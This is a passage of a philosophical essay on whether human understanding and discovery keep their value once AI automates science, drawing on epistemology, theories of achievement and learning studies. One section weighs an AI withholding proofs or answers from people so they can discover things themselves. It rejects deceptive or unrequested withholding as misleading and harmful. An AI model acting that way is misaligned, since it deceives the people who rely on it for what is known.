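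Whiting (2012), in *Epistemic Value and Achievement*, accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and rejects the second. A gardener who sees slugs on his lettuces understands at once why the lettuces are failing, without overcoming any obstacle. In a second example, the gardener's son tells him that slugs are eating the lettuces. The gardener already knows what slugs do to leaves, so he understands, but most of the credit belongs to his son.

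An AI could do for a scientist what the son did for the gardener. Admittedly, Dana Moshkovitz needed about three weeks, several expert colleagues and an AI model to understand the Unique Games proof, and doing so was an achievement by anyone's standard. Pritchard's second premise is much more plausible for frontier science like this than for the gardener's lettuce. But if understanding is valuable because it is hard to reach, a good teacher or a clear textbook would make it less valuable by making it easier to reach, which can't be right.

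Whiting's other, more fundamental objection is that achievement could at most explain the value of *coming to* understand something, not the value of understanding it afterwards. This is because whether a success is an achievement depends on how it came about. Climbing Everest is a great achievement, but sitting on the summit is not, even if climbing is the only way to get there. Making the world's largest rubber-band ball may also be an achievement, but the ball is still worthless. If Whiting is right, Pritchard's argument bears on whether people should make discoveries themselves, which is a separate question from whether they should understand what an AI has discovered.

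Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, also deny that understanding why something is so is always an achievement. They suggest that when such understanding is especially valuable, it is because the person has a rich background understanding of the whole subject. This seems right in the lettuce example. Nobody would much admire the gardener for knowing about the slugs, but an ecologist's understanding of how slugs, birds and rainfall affect one another would be worth having.

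In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Kvanvig starts from a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. A traveller with a true opinion about the road to Larissa gets there just as well as one who knows the way, which raises the question of why knowledge is better than true belief. Kvanvig argues that philosophers have no good answer. In his view, if a belief is already true, coming from a reliable source adds little to its value. Understanding does add something, because it involves grasping how pieces of information explain and support one another, and a person can learn any number of truths without grasping this.

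Kvanvig's account suits the oracle well, because the oracle's users could collect many correct answers without seeing how any two were connected. The account also avoids Whiting's deeper objection. It places the value in the grasp itself, not in how someone acquired it, so people who learned from an AI would lose nothing. But Kvanvig shows more convincingly that understanding differs from a collection of truths than that the difference is valuable for its own sake, so a reader who doubted that value at the start could accept most of what he says and still doubt it.

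### Pleasure, desire and worthless facts

A hedonist can explain why understanding seems good in itself. Working out why something is so usually feels good, and the hedonist thinks that this feeling is the only good in it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Silverstein argued in a 2000 paper that pleasure shapes all our desires, including those that seem to be for something else. People might therefore come to want understanding for its own sake only because it has so often pleased them. If the hedonist is right, people who enjoy research could keep doing it after full automation, as people still play chess, and an equally enjoyable pastime could replace anything they lost.

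A simpler machine than Nozick's tests this view more directly. Its one button produces the feeling of insight. A physicist presses it and feels that she finally understands quantum mechanics, though she cannot answer any question about it that she couldn't answer before. Unlike someone in Nozick's tank, she keeps her family and her real surroundings, so love of the familiar gives her little reason to refuse. The hedonist has to say that the feeling is as good for her as real understanding, provided it lasts as long and does no harm. Many people would find this hard to believe. The feeling is also close to the illusion of understanding that Messeri and Crockett feared AI tools would produce, which scientists do not usually regard as a harmless substitute for understanding.

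Still, some people might press the button. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced Nozick's machine with a pill that improves people's mood without changing what they perceive, and the share who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. People seem to mind artificial pleasure less when it leaves them in touch with the world.

According to a desire theory, a thing is good for people if it gives them what they want. Understanding is then good in itself for scientists who would be dissatisfied with an oracle, but not for the reader of Aaronson's blog who wanted AI to get on with curing diseases. This is a natural view for an AI whose job is to do what people want. The number of people on each side matters, and so does exactly what they want. A taxpayer who will never follow cosmology may want *somebody* to understand how the universe began, in which case a few cosmologists can satisfy a great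 many people.

The simplest version of the desire theory has the uncomfortable implication that if children grow up with AI doing all the science and never come to want explanations, they are missing nothing. Some desire theorists avoid this by counting only what people would want if they were well informed. It would then matter whether those children would want to understand the world if they knew what understanding it was like. That seems a better test, though no one can yet say whether they would.

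Worthless facts are a problem for anyone who thinks that all understanding is good. Each blade of grass on a lawn grows where it does for a reason, involving the fall of a seed, the soil and the last pass of the mower. Someone could spend years working out these reasons and come to understand the pattern of the whole lawn. It is hard to believe that this would make their life or the world better.

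One possible reply is that knowing the history of a single blade of grass would add value, but only a tiny amount. A more convincing reply is that the value of understanding depends on its depth, meaning how much else it explains. Knowing why plants grow towards the light helps explain every lawn and forest, whereas knowing the history of one blade explains only that blade. The philosopher Thomas Hurka ranks knowledge in roughly this way, with general principles that explain many other things at the top.

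Heidari and Mohseni follow the philosopher Philip Kitcher in holding that human interests, rather than depth, determine which questions are significant. Questions can rank differently by the two standards. The cause of a rare childhood disease may explain little else but matter enormously to the families affected, while a deep theorem about infinite sets may interest few people. Depth is the safer standard for someone defending the final value of understanding, because if understanding is worth having only where people are interested, its value begins to depend on what they happen to want.

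Either way, the claim is now the narrower one that only some understanding has significant value. People lose almost nothing by leaving an AI to handle a routine result that explains nothing else. The case for keeping human understanding is strongest for ideas that explain much of a subject.

### Most people never understood frontier science

Few people have understood the frontier science of their day, but people benefited from it anyway, and most did not feel deprived. Scientists' understanding is limited too. Heidari and Mohseni point out, as an objection to their own view, that few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. If a few specialists understood the Unique Games proof and then forgot it, almost everyone else would be where they were before, so it is unclear whose good would be lost.

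Heidari and Mohseni reply that AI differs from earlier tools. In the past, when one group stopped doing a task, the understanding it required usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers, specialists and teachers. Earlier tools also took over single steps and left people to judge the results. AI can take over the whole research cycle, including criticism, without any human keeping the understanding it displaces.

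This difference is real, but Heidari and Mohseni value the old arrangement chiefly because others could question and contest the people who understood. That matters a great deal if the AI might be wrong or have aims of its own, but much less if the AI is aligned and better than people at finding its own mistakes. The difference also does not show that anyone other than the specialists loses something good in itself.

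The specialists do lose something, because for many of them understanding a subject is among the best things in their lives. Anyone who thinks understanding is good in itself should count this loss. But there are few specialists, and if theirs were the only loss, it would resemble the decline of any other absorbing profession. Societies do not usually hold back useful inventions to preserve a profession.

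People who aren't specialists have more to lose than the objection implies. Millions of them partly understand why there are seasons, why children resemble their parents and why a vaccine protects them. They learned this from teachers and writers, who learned it from specialists. If specialists no longer understood new results, the public might stop learning about them too. But an aligned AI could write the books and teach the classes, and might do it better. Whether the public loses out therefore depends less on who did the research than on whether the AI explains the results and people make the effort to learn them.

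One might also think that understanding belongs to humanity as a whole. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and many others think of it as something *we* did. Similarly, it may be good that humanity knows why the stars shine, even though most people could not explain it. This idea probably explains much of the unease about AI and science. But it is not obvious who benefits. A hedonist can explain the benefit if other people merely feel proud, and a desire theorist can explain it if they merely want somebody to understand the stars. Anyone who thinks the value goes beyond pleasure and satisfied desires has to say that it is simply better for there to be a species that understands its universe.

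People who call understanding "good in itself" may mean that it is good *for people*, because their own lives go better when they have it, or that it is good *for the world*, because the world is better for containing it, whether or not anyone benefits. Nozick had the first sense in view when he asked which life would be better for the person living it, and Ross had the second when he compared whole universes. How well someone can answer the next objection depends on which sense they mean.

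### Whether an AI's understanding would do as well

If the world is better for containing understanding, it is hard to see why the understanding has to be human. In *Science Needs Scientists*, the physicist Iulia Georgescu argues that AI may make many discoveries but that understanding them still depends on human investigators. She draws on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that a theory is intelligible when scientists have the skills to use it fruitfully. Two readers of her essay were not convinced, and one asked what human scientists have that another layer of AI, built to apply the discoveries, would lack.

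De Regt's definition of understanding doesn't mention humans, and neither do the ordinary tests for it. An AI that is better than people at every part of research would pass those tests more easily than they do. If its understanding counts, fully automating research would greatly increase the amount of understanding in the world.

Heidari and Mohseni count only human understanding, because they think science serves human ends. They add that if an AI understood the world and no human did, people would have control over nature without understanding it.

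This answer depends on human ends, and it works for two of Heidari and Mohseni's three reasons. People cannot use an AI's understanding to check that same AI, and they cannot govern themselves by having something else understand their situation. But both reasons concern what understanding is used for. The answer gives little support to the third reason, that understanding is "valuable in its own right", because that phrase applies to an AI's understanding as easily as to a person's. Heidari and Mohseni do not discuss whether science should also serve an AI's purposes, if an AI ever came to have any.

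Someone who thinks understanding is good for the world could exclude an AI's understanding by arguing that understanding has value only if somebody is aware of it. An unconscious AI might then prove theorems all day without adding anything of final value. This may be correct, but it makes the case for human science depend on AI systems not being conscious, which nobody can confirm at present.

It is also unclear how the value of understanding would add up across minds. If every mind that understands something adds to the value of the world, then a company could add a vast amount of value by running a million copies of an AI that understands the Riemann hypothesis, and human mathematicians would contribute very little of the total. If it only matters whether something is understood at all, then one AI is enough, and a person who also understands it adds nothing. Neither way of counting gives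 people a special reason to understand science.

The claim that understanding is good *for people* is much stronger here. An AI's understanding can't replace a person's, just as one person's friendships can't replace another's. If Ana's life goes better because she understands how living things evolve, she does not get that benefit when an AI understands it instead. This does not rule out that understanding might also be good for the AI.

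But this view faces the earlier objection again. If understanding is good only for the people who have it, frontier science has only ever been good in this way for a few people. Appealing to humanity as a whole seemed to solve that problem, but unless the appeal refers to something that people enjoy or want, it is a claim about the world, and then it is hard to exclude an AI's understanding.

The most defensible position is therefore that understanding is good for each person who has it, and better the deeper it goes. On this view, we get more of this good by helping more people understand more things, and an AI that explains its discoveries patiently to anyone who asks might do that better than universities ever have. The position is a strong argument against an AI that gives answers without explaining them, but it gives little support to the idea that people have to do the research themselves.

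### How much understanding is worth

Even this modest claim does not settle whether an aligned AI should hold back from any research, because something with final value may count for a little or a lot.

Skelton (2024) explains in *Heterarchy and Hierarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good* that Ross's 1930 list of things good in themselves had four entries: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and justice, by which he meant happiness in proportion to merit. Ross ranked virtue infinitely above mere knowledge. In 1939 he replaced knowledge with intellectual and artistic activity, which he placed alongside virtue at the top of the list. He counted some form of intellectual life as good in itself throughout, but changed his mind about how it ranked against other goods.

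Skelton finds such absolute rankings implausible. He argues that a small loss of virtue could be worth accepting to prevent a great deal of pain. The same must be true of understanding. If any amount of intellectual activity outranked any amount of other people's pleasure, an afternoon of good mathematics would be worth more than all the happiness a new medicine could bring.

Rowland describes a more believable view, on which reality is good for people in itself but pleasure is a greater good. This fits De Brigard's results, since far more students were willing to leave the machine for a comfortable real life than for a prison cell. Someone could hold the same view of understanding, and prefer a world where people understood their medicines, but not if getting the explanations caused more than a little suffering.

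Writers on AI and science often skip this step. In a February 2026 editorial, *In Defense of (Human-led) Science*, the computer scientist Chirag Shah concludes that a world in which people have discoveries but no longer practise science would be impoverished "in ways that matter more than any efficiency gain could compensate". He may be right about the impoverishment, but he does not say what the gains might be, and his claim covers all of them. Few people would agree with it if the gain were a treatment for malaria ten years sooner.

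Heidari and Mohseni are more careful. They admit that money and effort spent on understanding results that already work cannot go towards finding new ones, and that speed may matter more than understanding in an extreme emergency. They say that their reasons for valuing understanding justify this loss in ordinary times, but they do not estimate how large it is. To judge whether they are right, one would need to compare the understanding that full automation would take away, including how deep it was and how many people would have had it, with what people would gain, including the lives that earlier treatments would save.

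## Whether it matters that people make the discoveries

Suppose an AI makes every discovery from now on and teaches each one well to anyone who wants to learn it, so that people understand more science than they ever have. If understanding is good for each person who has it, these people have a great deal of that good, but they made none of the new discoveries.

Having an AI make the discoveries is a loss only if finding things out is worth something apart from the understanding it brings. Thomas Hurka thinks it is. In a lecture that Moore reports, Hurka treated knowledge and achievement as parallel but distinct goods. In knowledge, the way the world is explains why a person's belief is justified, while in achievement, a person's competence explains why the world came out as they intended. People taught by the AI would get plenty of knowledge and some achievement, since learning a hard proof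 is an achievement, but none of them would make a discovery like Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The two goods are harder to separate if people understand best what they have worked out for themselves. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Joy in Discovery*, suggests that someone who has spent months attacking a problem from every side understands the answer in a way that someone who is simply told it cannot. If he is right, a perfect teacher would often set a problem instead of explaining the answer, as good teachers do now. But this gives people a reason to work things out, not to be the first to do so, since a student can struggle just as usefully with a theorem from 1850. It is also unclear how much struggle people need. Dana Moshkovitz needed only weeks with the Unique Games proof, but a newcomer might have got much less from the same weeks.

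### Proving a theorem that the AI already has

Imagine a number theorist, Ruth, who spends two years proving a theorem that the AI had proved before she started. She knows this, but she has never looked at the AI's proof.

Ruth has achieved something, according to the account of achievement that Bradford (2016) summarises from her book in *Featured Philosop-her*. An achievement is a difficult process, competently carried out, that ends in a product. Climbing Everest and winning at chess are achievements, but reaching the summit by helicopter and winning the lottery are not. The product may be worthless in itself, like standing on a finish line. *Review of Gwen Bradford* (von Kriegstein, 2016) explains that difficulty depends on how much intense effort the activity takes from this particular person, and competence on whether she has enough justified true beliefs about how her actions bring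 the product about. Ruth worked just as hard as she would have if no machine had a proof on file, and she knows how each of her steps leads to the next.

Bradford explains the value of achievement through perfectionism, the view that it is good for people to exercise the capacities most characteristic of human beings. Difficult work exercises the will and competent work exercises reason, whether or not the person doing the work is the first to make a discovery.

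Being first doesn't guarantee an achievement either. Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, mentions Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China who used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture, which professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. How great an achievement this was for Jin depends on how much of the hard and competent work Jin did rather than ChatGPT.

The AI does make Ruth's task a little easier, even though she never looks at its proof. *on really trying* repeats a story about the mathematician Claude Shannon, who was stuck on a jigsaw puzzle as a boy when his brother walked past and remarked that he could tell him something. That remark alone was a hint. Similarly, Ruth knows that her theorem is true and can be proved, so she will not waste a year looking for a counterexample.

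Critics of Bradford's account think it gives effort too much weight. Von Kriegstein points out that if difficulty depends only on the effort a person makes, a third-grader who struggles to swim a mile may achieve as much as Michael Phelps does in winning Olympic gold. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) argues that an achievement can exercise any of several human capacities, not just the will. These objections seem right, but neither counts against Ruth's achievement. Her theorem is still difficult if we judge difficulty by how hard a task is for people in general, just as Phelps's race is hard for swimmers even though a speedboat would win it.

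Hurka's account is less comforting. In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, he also holds that difficult activities are good as such, and he offers a simple model of how good they are. Each goal a person reaches is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal she reached as a means to it. If she proves a theorem that rests on two lemmas, each of which rests on two smaller steps, the four steps are worth 1 each, the lemmas 3 each and the theorem 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated results would total only 7. The numbers are only illustrative, but the results are sensible. If Ruth had let the AI prove one of the lemmas for her, including its two steps, her total would fall to 9. If she had asked for the whole proof, it would be about 1.

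The model can also be used to estimate how much a person loses when an AI makes a discovery first. A goal counts only if the person reaches it. If Ruth's goal was to prove the theorem, she keeps all 17 units. If her goal was to settle an open question, she keeps only the 10 units she gained on the way, because the AI had already settled it. Two mathematicians could therefore do exactly the same work and lose different amounts, depending on their goals.

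Hurka thinks an achievement has further value when its goal is good in itself. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who spends his life working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of him, his life's work was better than if the city had sunk. For the same reason, Hurka thinks we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov, even if beating the world at chess is as hard as freeing a country. If pushing a button cured every disease, people could still go through the procedures of medicine, but their work would lack the value that comes from actually curing someone.

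So under full automation, people could still have the value of doing something difficult, but not that of bringing about a good that would not otherwise exist. How much a scientist loses depends on the field. A cancer researcher may lose most of what made the work worth doing. Ruth may lose less, because her theorem might never have helped anyone and her proof still gives her a deep understanding of it.

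### Whether research would become a game

Hurka's argument builds on *The Grasshopper*, a 1978 book by the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his full definition, a player has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, and the player accepts them because they make the activity possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing a game, since he would use the machine if he could.

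Suits then imagined a Utopia in which machines supply whatever people want. One character builds houses by carpentry, though he could order them by telepathy. A scientist works out answers for herself, though all of them are already on file. Suits concluded that everything people did in Utopia would be a game, and that playing games must therefore be the highest good. But his hero, the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, predicts that people will decide a life of games is not worth living. They will persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again, and they will eventually outlaw the machines. Anyone who wants people to keep doing science when an AI can do it better may be persuading themselves in the same way.

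Whether Ruth is playing a game depends on her goal. If she wants there to be a proof, she is playing, because she could open the AI's file. If she wants to understand the theorem, she is playing unless two years of work give her a better understanding than the AI's best lessons would, in which case the work is the most efficient means available. Even if she is playing, understanding the theorem is a goal worth having. Hurka says that the goals of games are trivial, which is true of golf, but Suits's definition doesn't require it, so research in Utopia could be a game and still have a valuable goal. John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of *Games and the Good*, thinks the main good in games is play itself and not achievement. If he is right, even scientists who were only playing would keep most of that good.

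The precedent of chess supports Bradford's view that an achievement is still an achievement even if something else could have done it better. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997, and the best players now have no chance against a good program. Yet a great many people still play chess. They study with programs but consider it cheating to use one during a game. Winning a tournament is as hard as ever, because the opponents are people.

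The comparison with chess works best for the part of mathematics that was already a sport. Chess is a game, and nobody outside it depends on the result, so players can ban programs without hurting anyone. Science has a purpose outside itself, and a hospital that banned a better diagnostician so that its doctors could test their skill would harm its patients. Chess players can also start a new game whenever they want, but once a theorem has been proved, nobody else can be the first to prove it. Chess also has spectators who will pay to watch, and few branches of algebra are likely to attract them.

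Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what purposes people could have in a "solved world", where technology does everything better than they can. They could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do. But Bostrom also thinks that some purposes that aren't artificial might survive, because human effort is part of what somebody wants. If a woman wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a machine with a better voice can't take his place. Traditions and respect for the dead might supply similar purposes. In science, people would have a real reason to make discoveries if enough others wanted a person to make them. But that reason would be only as strong as the others' wish, which a patient waiting for a drug is unlikely to share.

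### Being first

Yudkowsky retells a story about one of the first physicists to realise that stars burn by nuclear fusion. When his girlfriend remarked on how beautifully they shone, he said that he was the only man in the world who knew why. Yudkowsky doesn't object to the thrill, but he asks why it should depend on nobody else knowing. He offers three explanations. The kindest is that people struggle for months only with problems they can't look up, so when they find the answer, everything becomes clear at once. A less kind one is that people value whatever took them a lot of effort. The least kind is that they enjoy beating everyone else.

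Yudkowsky argues that it makes no sense to care about being first. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks it is, someone far away has already found the answer to every question that has one. So if other people's knowledge spoiled a discovery, no one could ever enjoy making one. He concludes that a mystery is personal, and that anyone who doesn't know the answer can have the full joy of finding it.

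A reader of the post replied that a neighbour who knows the answer, unlike an alien, can tell you. This is a fair point about spoilers, and it applies especially to an AI on every phone. But it doesn't show that Ruth's discovery is worth less if she never asks.

Yudkowsky also concedes that the joy of telling your civilisation something it didn't know is available only once per discovery. This is close to the value Hurka found in bringing about a good that would not otherwise exist, and an AI that discovered everything would leave none of it for people. But it was always scarce, since most people never had a chance to discover anything new, and whenever one scientist did, everyone else lost the chance to be first to that discovery.

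All this assumes that an AI can make discoveries, which some philosophers deny. Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini holds that a finding counts as a discovery only if it expresses the finder's competence in the field. That would explain why the Chinese farmers who dug up pieces of the Terracotta Army in 1974 did not make a scientific discovery. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, answer with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year PhD student, she noticed a recurring bit of "scruff" in the output of a new radio telescope. She could not explain it or say why it mattered, but she kept collecting data and took it to her supervisor. The signal came from the first known pulsar, and hardly anyone denies that she discovered it.

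Duede and Friedman conclude that discovering something means revealing a gap in knowledge or bridging one. They think an AI system has already done this. Their example is bin packing, the task of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins as possible without knowing which items are still to come. Researchers had a language model write packing rules, scored each rule automatically and fed the best ones back to the model, repeating this about a million times. The system arrived at a new rule that packs bins tightly but avoids leaving small, useless gaps. The researchers could not have found the rule alone, so Duede and Friedman credit the AI system with discovering it, although they do not think the system should win prizes.

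Their definition depends heavily on the word "succeed". The farmers' digging also exposed a gap in what archaeologists knew, but Duede and Friedman exclude it because it was an accident. Bell Burnell's finding was more than an accident because she paid attention and followed it up, which looks like a modest form of competence. The dispute hardly matters for an AI that is better than people at every part of research, because it would count as a discoverer by either standard. But if the bin-packing system had no grasp of what it was doing, then by Bradford's account it made a discovery without achieving anything. An AI could therefore take away people's chances of being first without adding any achievements.

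### What mathematicians said they had lost

The mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in the autumn of 2026 did not all value the same things. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026) reports that Ben Green of Oxford told them a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat".

Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, stressed the importance of insight. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on a blog about the proof language Lean, gives his example of elliptic curves, a kind of cubic equation. A curve's rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. The two mathematicians who found a curve of rank 29 could explain geometrically where it came from. The new curves of rank 30 and 31 were presented only as equations, and Scholze said that "we didn't *learn* anything really". An AI that explained its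 results would fully answer this complaint.

Other mathematicians cared about solving problems. *Math, Beauty, and Ego* (2026), by A.T., an undergraduate in Britain, quotes Timothy Gowers's recent admission that his main motive for becoming a mathematician was the dream of solving unsolved problems, preferably famous ones. G. H. Hardy was blunter about his schooldays: "I wanted to beat other boys". After discovering the surreal numbers, John Conway spent six weeks thinking partly about how beautiful they were and partly "how clever you are, John". For many mathematicians, joy in the subject has evidently always been hard to distinguish from joy in being good at it.

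A.T. went running in the rain to get away from the news that an AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, and then wondered why, since the theorems A.T. loved were as beautiful as before. An older professor who works on the same equations wrote back that their beauty was safe, but that "most of us would not be content with pure contemplation". A.T. first attributed this to ego, but later decided that ego was too harsh a word for wanting to take part.

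The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz told Thompson about a letter in which Archimedes predicted that later discoverers would add to his theorems. Strogatz feels that the letter was addressed to people like him, and that AI has interrupted a conversation among mathematicians that is more than two thousand years old. Continuing it is the kind of purpose Bostrom had in mind, since only people can keep up a human tradition. Mathematicians can still do so, but they can no longer assume that one of them will make the next important contribution.

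Some said they had lost this. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, cried on the night of the October release and said, "They have annihilated my field of research." Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, who does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Even a perfect teacher would not make up for either man's loss.

These statements come from people who were in shock and who chose to speak. Xena, by contrast, describes waking up every morning excited about the future of the field. Sceptics on social media also accused mathematicians of claiming that understanding had been the point all along only once AI began to prove hard theorems. Xena replies that experts always knew that the prize-winning results brought new understanding. That is true, but the confessions of Hardy and Gowers suggest that the sceptics are partly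 right. If understanding had been all that mathematicians wanted, the prospect of an AI that explained everything beautifully would console them. It does not console Kirwin Hampshire, a PhD student. *The Dark Night of Mathematics* (Hampshire, 2026), written in July, considers a future in which AI proofs are elegant and clear and people still write their own for fun. It calls this story a way of coping and adds that nobody would pay for mathematics done this way.

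His last point concerns a different kind of loss, which is that mathematicians would no longer be needed. Governments could pay people to do mathematics that nobody needs, as they pay orchestras to play music that anyone can hear on a recording, but the money would not make the mathematicians necessary again.

### An AI that keeps answers back

If people value making discoveries, an aligned AI has a reason to leave some for them. A similar issue arose in September 2026, when mathematicians learned that OpenAI had many important results it had not yet published. According to Xena, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a committee of senior mathematicians, asked the AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on their private models. The group wanted the companies to stop looking for answers in private, not to hide answers.

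It would be hard for an AI to hide its answers and still be candid. Suppose it has proved Ruth's theorem but lets her believe that the question is open. Even if it never lies, she relies on it to say what is known, and she will plan two years of her life on that false belief. An aligned AI does not deceive people, so it would not do this. Hiding the proof would also fail to leave the discovery to Ruth. Duede and Friedman argue that someone can make a discovery that the scientific community never takes up. They use the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, who showed that handwashing prevented deadly fevers and whose colleagues rejected the idea. By the same reasoning, an AI with a secret proof has already made the discovery. Ruth would only *think* she was first, rather like someone in Nozick's experience machine.

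The AI could instead admit that it has the proof and refuse to show it. This is honest, but it gives Ruth the same hint that Shannon got from his brother, and the AI would also have to refuse anyone else who asked for the proof. It would be better for the AI to say openly that it will not work on the problem. That way it deceives nobody and has no proof to withhold, and if Ruth finds one, she will be the first to do so.

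Even then, other people may need the answer. A pharmacist could lock up a medicine so that a gifted locksmith has the satisfaction of opening the cabinet. Opening it might save a patient's life, which on Hurka's account would make it a finer achievement than opening an empty cabinet, but no decent pharmacist would lock up the medicine for that reason. Hurka mentions a parallel from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who thought compassion for real pain was a greater good than compassion for imaginary pain, and noted that the best possible world could not contain it. Nobody concludes that we should keep some pain going for the sake of the compassion. Being needed is likewise a real good, and people lose it when the need goes, but it cannot justify preserving the need.

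That rules out holding back medical research, and it makes holding back even pure mathematics riskier than it looks. One of the November results that Pagel lists concerns the number of steps it takes to multiply large grids of numbers, an operation that much software depends on. An AI that was good at predicting applications could hold back only on problems that were very unlikely to have any. The harm would then be small but not zero, since a retired mathematician of eighty-five who has wondered about a conjecture all her life might prefer to hear the answer now.

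Work can still be an achievement when someone keeps it difficult on purpose. Bradford points to people who bake bread when they could easily buy better bread, and Everest climbers choose not to go up by helicopter. But it matters who chooses the difficulty. Hurka finds two goods in playing a game for its own sake: the difficulty and the player's love of the difficulty. If an AI makes Ruth's work hard without asking her, she may get only the first. She would then be like Suits's farmer, who works by hand because he has no machine, rather than the golfer, who could pick up the ball but chooses not to.

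Ruth can get both goods by choosing not to look. Some mathematicians have made this choice. Xena describes the Association for Human Mathematics, which lets members commit to doing research entirely without AI, and Scholze has said that he will "die on that hill". Nobody deceives these mathematicians, their choice doesn't make any patient wait longer, and they can change their minds.

They may change their minds too easily. Another reader of *Joy in Discovery* had stopped enjoying computer adventure games once the solutions were online, because he couldn't help looking them up when he got frustrated. Xena describes a PhD student who was stuck on a lemma until ChatGPT proved it at the first attempt, which left the student wondering what the point was. An aligned AI could help by withholding answers *on request*. Ruth could tell it to give her no more than a hint before June, even if she asks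 for the answer in April. This raises none of the earlier problems, because only the person who made the request goes without the answers.

Ruth cannot, by herself, stop other people from using the AI to prove her theorem before she does, and she will hear about it when they do. A field could agree to leave certain problems to people, and if little depended on the answers, an aligned AI would have good reason to respect that. But the agreement would bind only those who had joined it. At the speed of the October results, one curious outsider could end the arrangement in an afternoon with the AI's help. If the AI refused, it would be withholding an answer from someone who had never agreed to go without it.

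## Whether people can keep understanding a science they no longer practise

An AI's explanations add to people's understanding only if people can still follow them. The argument against full automation assumes that people who stop doing science gradually stop understanding it, and that before long they could not follow the explanations. Nobody can test this directly yet, because no field has handed all its research to AI.

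### How understanding could fade

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described science as a tradition that people carry, and it includes skills nobody can fully write down. A student of microscopy learns to tell a living cell from a speck of dirt by looking at hundreds of both beside someone who already can. Similarly, a mathematician who works on a hard problem for months learns which methods fail and roughly why, and papers rarely record those failures. In an interview that Crooked Timber (2026) quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao compared using AI on such problems to reaching a site by helicopter: "You miss all the benefits of the journey itself."

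Heidari and Mohseni draw on Polanyi to argue that understanding lasts only if each generation of researchers trains the next. AI could interrupt this by first taking over the routine work newcomers used to learn from, such as fixing code and running standard analyses. They can still read about a method, but they have never seen it go wrong, so they are poor judges of whether someone else has used it properly. A researcher who cannot program, for example, cannot faithfully check a simulation, however plausible an AI makes it sound. When the older scientists retire, these newcomers become the teachers, and they can pass on only what they know. After a generation or two, a field might have excellent textbooks but nobody who could say where they are misleading. Heidari and Mohseni think incentives already push this way, because senior researchers gain more from working with AI than from the slow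 work of training students.

The first stage is the easiest to doubt. Newcomers need practice, but not on new research, and an aligned AI could set exercises that let them make all the classic mistakes. It might also coach physical skills. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three randomised trials in which 281 medical students with no surgical experience learned surgical techniques. In one trial, students with an AI tutor did about as well as students with a human expert, and in another they did better. So newcomers may not always need a human expert to learn a skill that nobody can write down. But it is unclear why anyone would do years of exercises for a job that no longer exists.

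### Experiments in which people learned less with AI

The experiment with programmers that Heidari and Mohseni cite examined what happens when AI takes over practice. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to solve two problems with it, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The assisted group scored about 4 points lower, and the gap was widest on questions about finding bugs.

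The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, and the median programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned the library largely by fixing those errors, as one would expect from Polanyi's view. Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Those who relied on it to write or repair their code averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it for explanations averaged 65% or more. But only two to seven people used the assistant in each way, and they chose how to use it, so the better learners may have asked better questions.

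Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a much larger experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with a chatbot similar to ordinary ChatGPT, a second with a tutor that used teachers' advice and gave hints instead of answers, and a third without AI. The chatbot raised students' practice results by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On a later exam without AI, however, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The hints removed most of this loss but, as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out, did not clearly produce a gain, so students could do more than twice as well in practice and end up no better at mathematics.

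The same thing may be happening outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out. It compares problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems that they couldn't. Students spent less time on the first kind and learned less from them. The paper also describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people who had used AI gave up sooner when they later worked without it. Giving up sooner would be a serious handicap in research, because researchers are normally stuck.

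### Experiments in which people learned more

Hamsa Bastani, who led the Turkish study, is also one of dozens of co-authors on a trial that found the opposite. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. They invited instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, and randomly chose which classes would start using them immediately and which would wait a term. The instructors built tutors, coaches that asked questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. Most required students to attempt a problem before seeing an answer.

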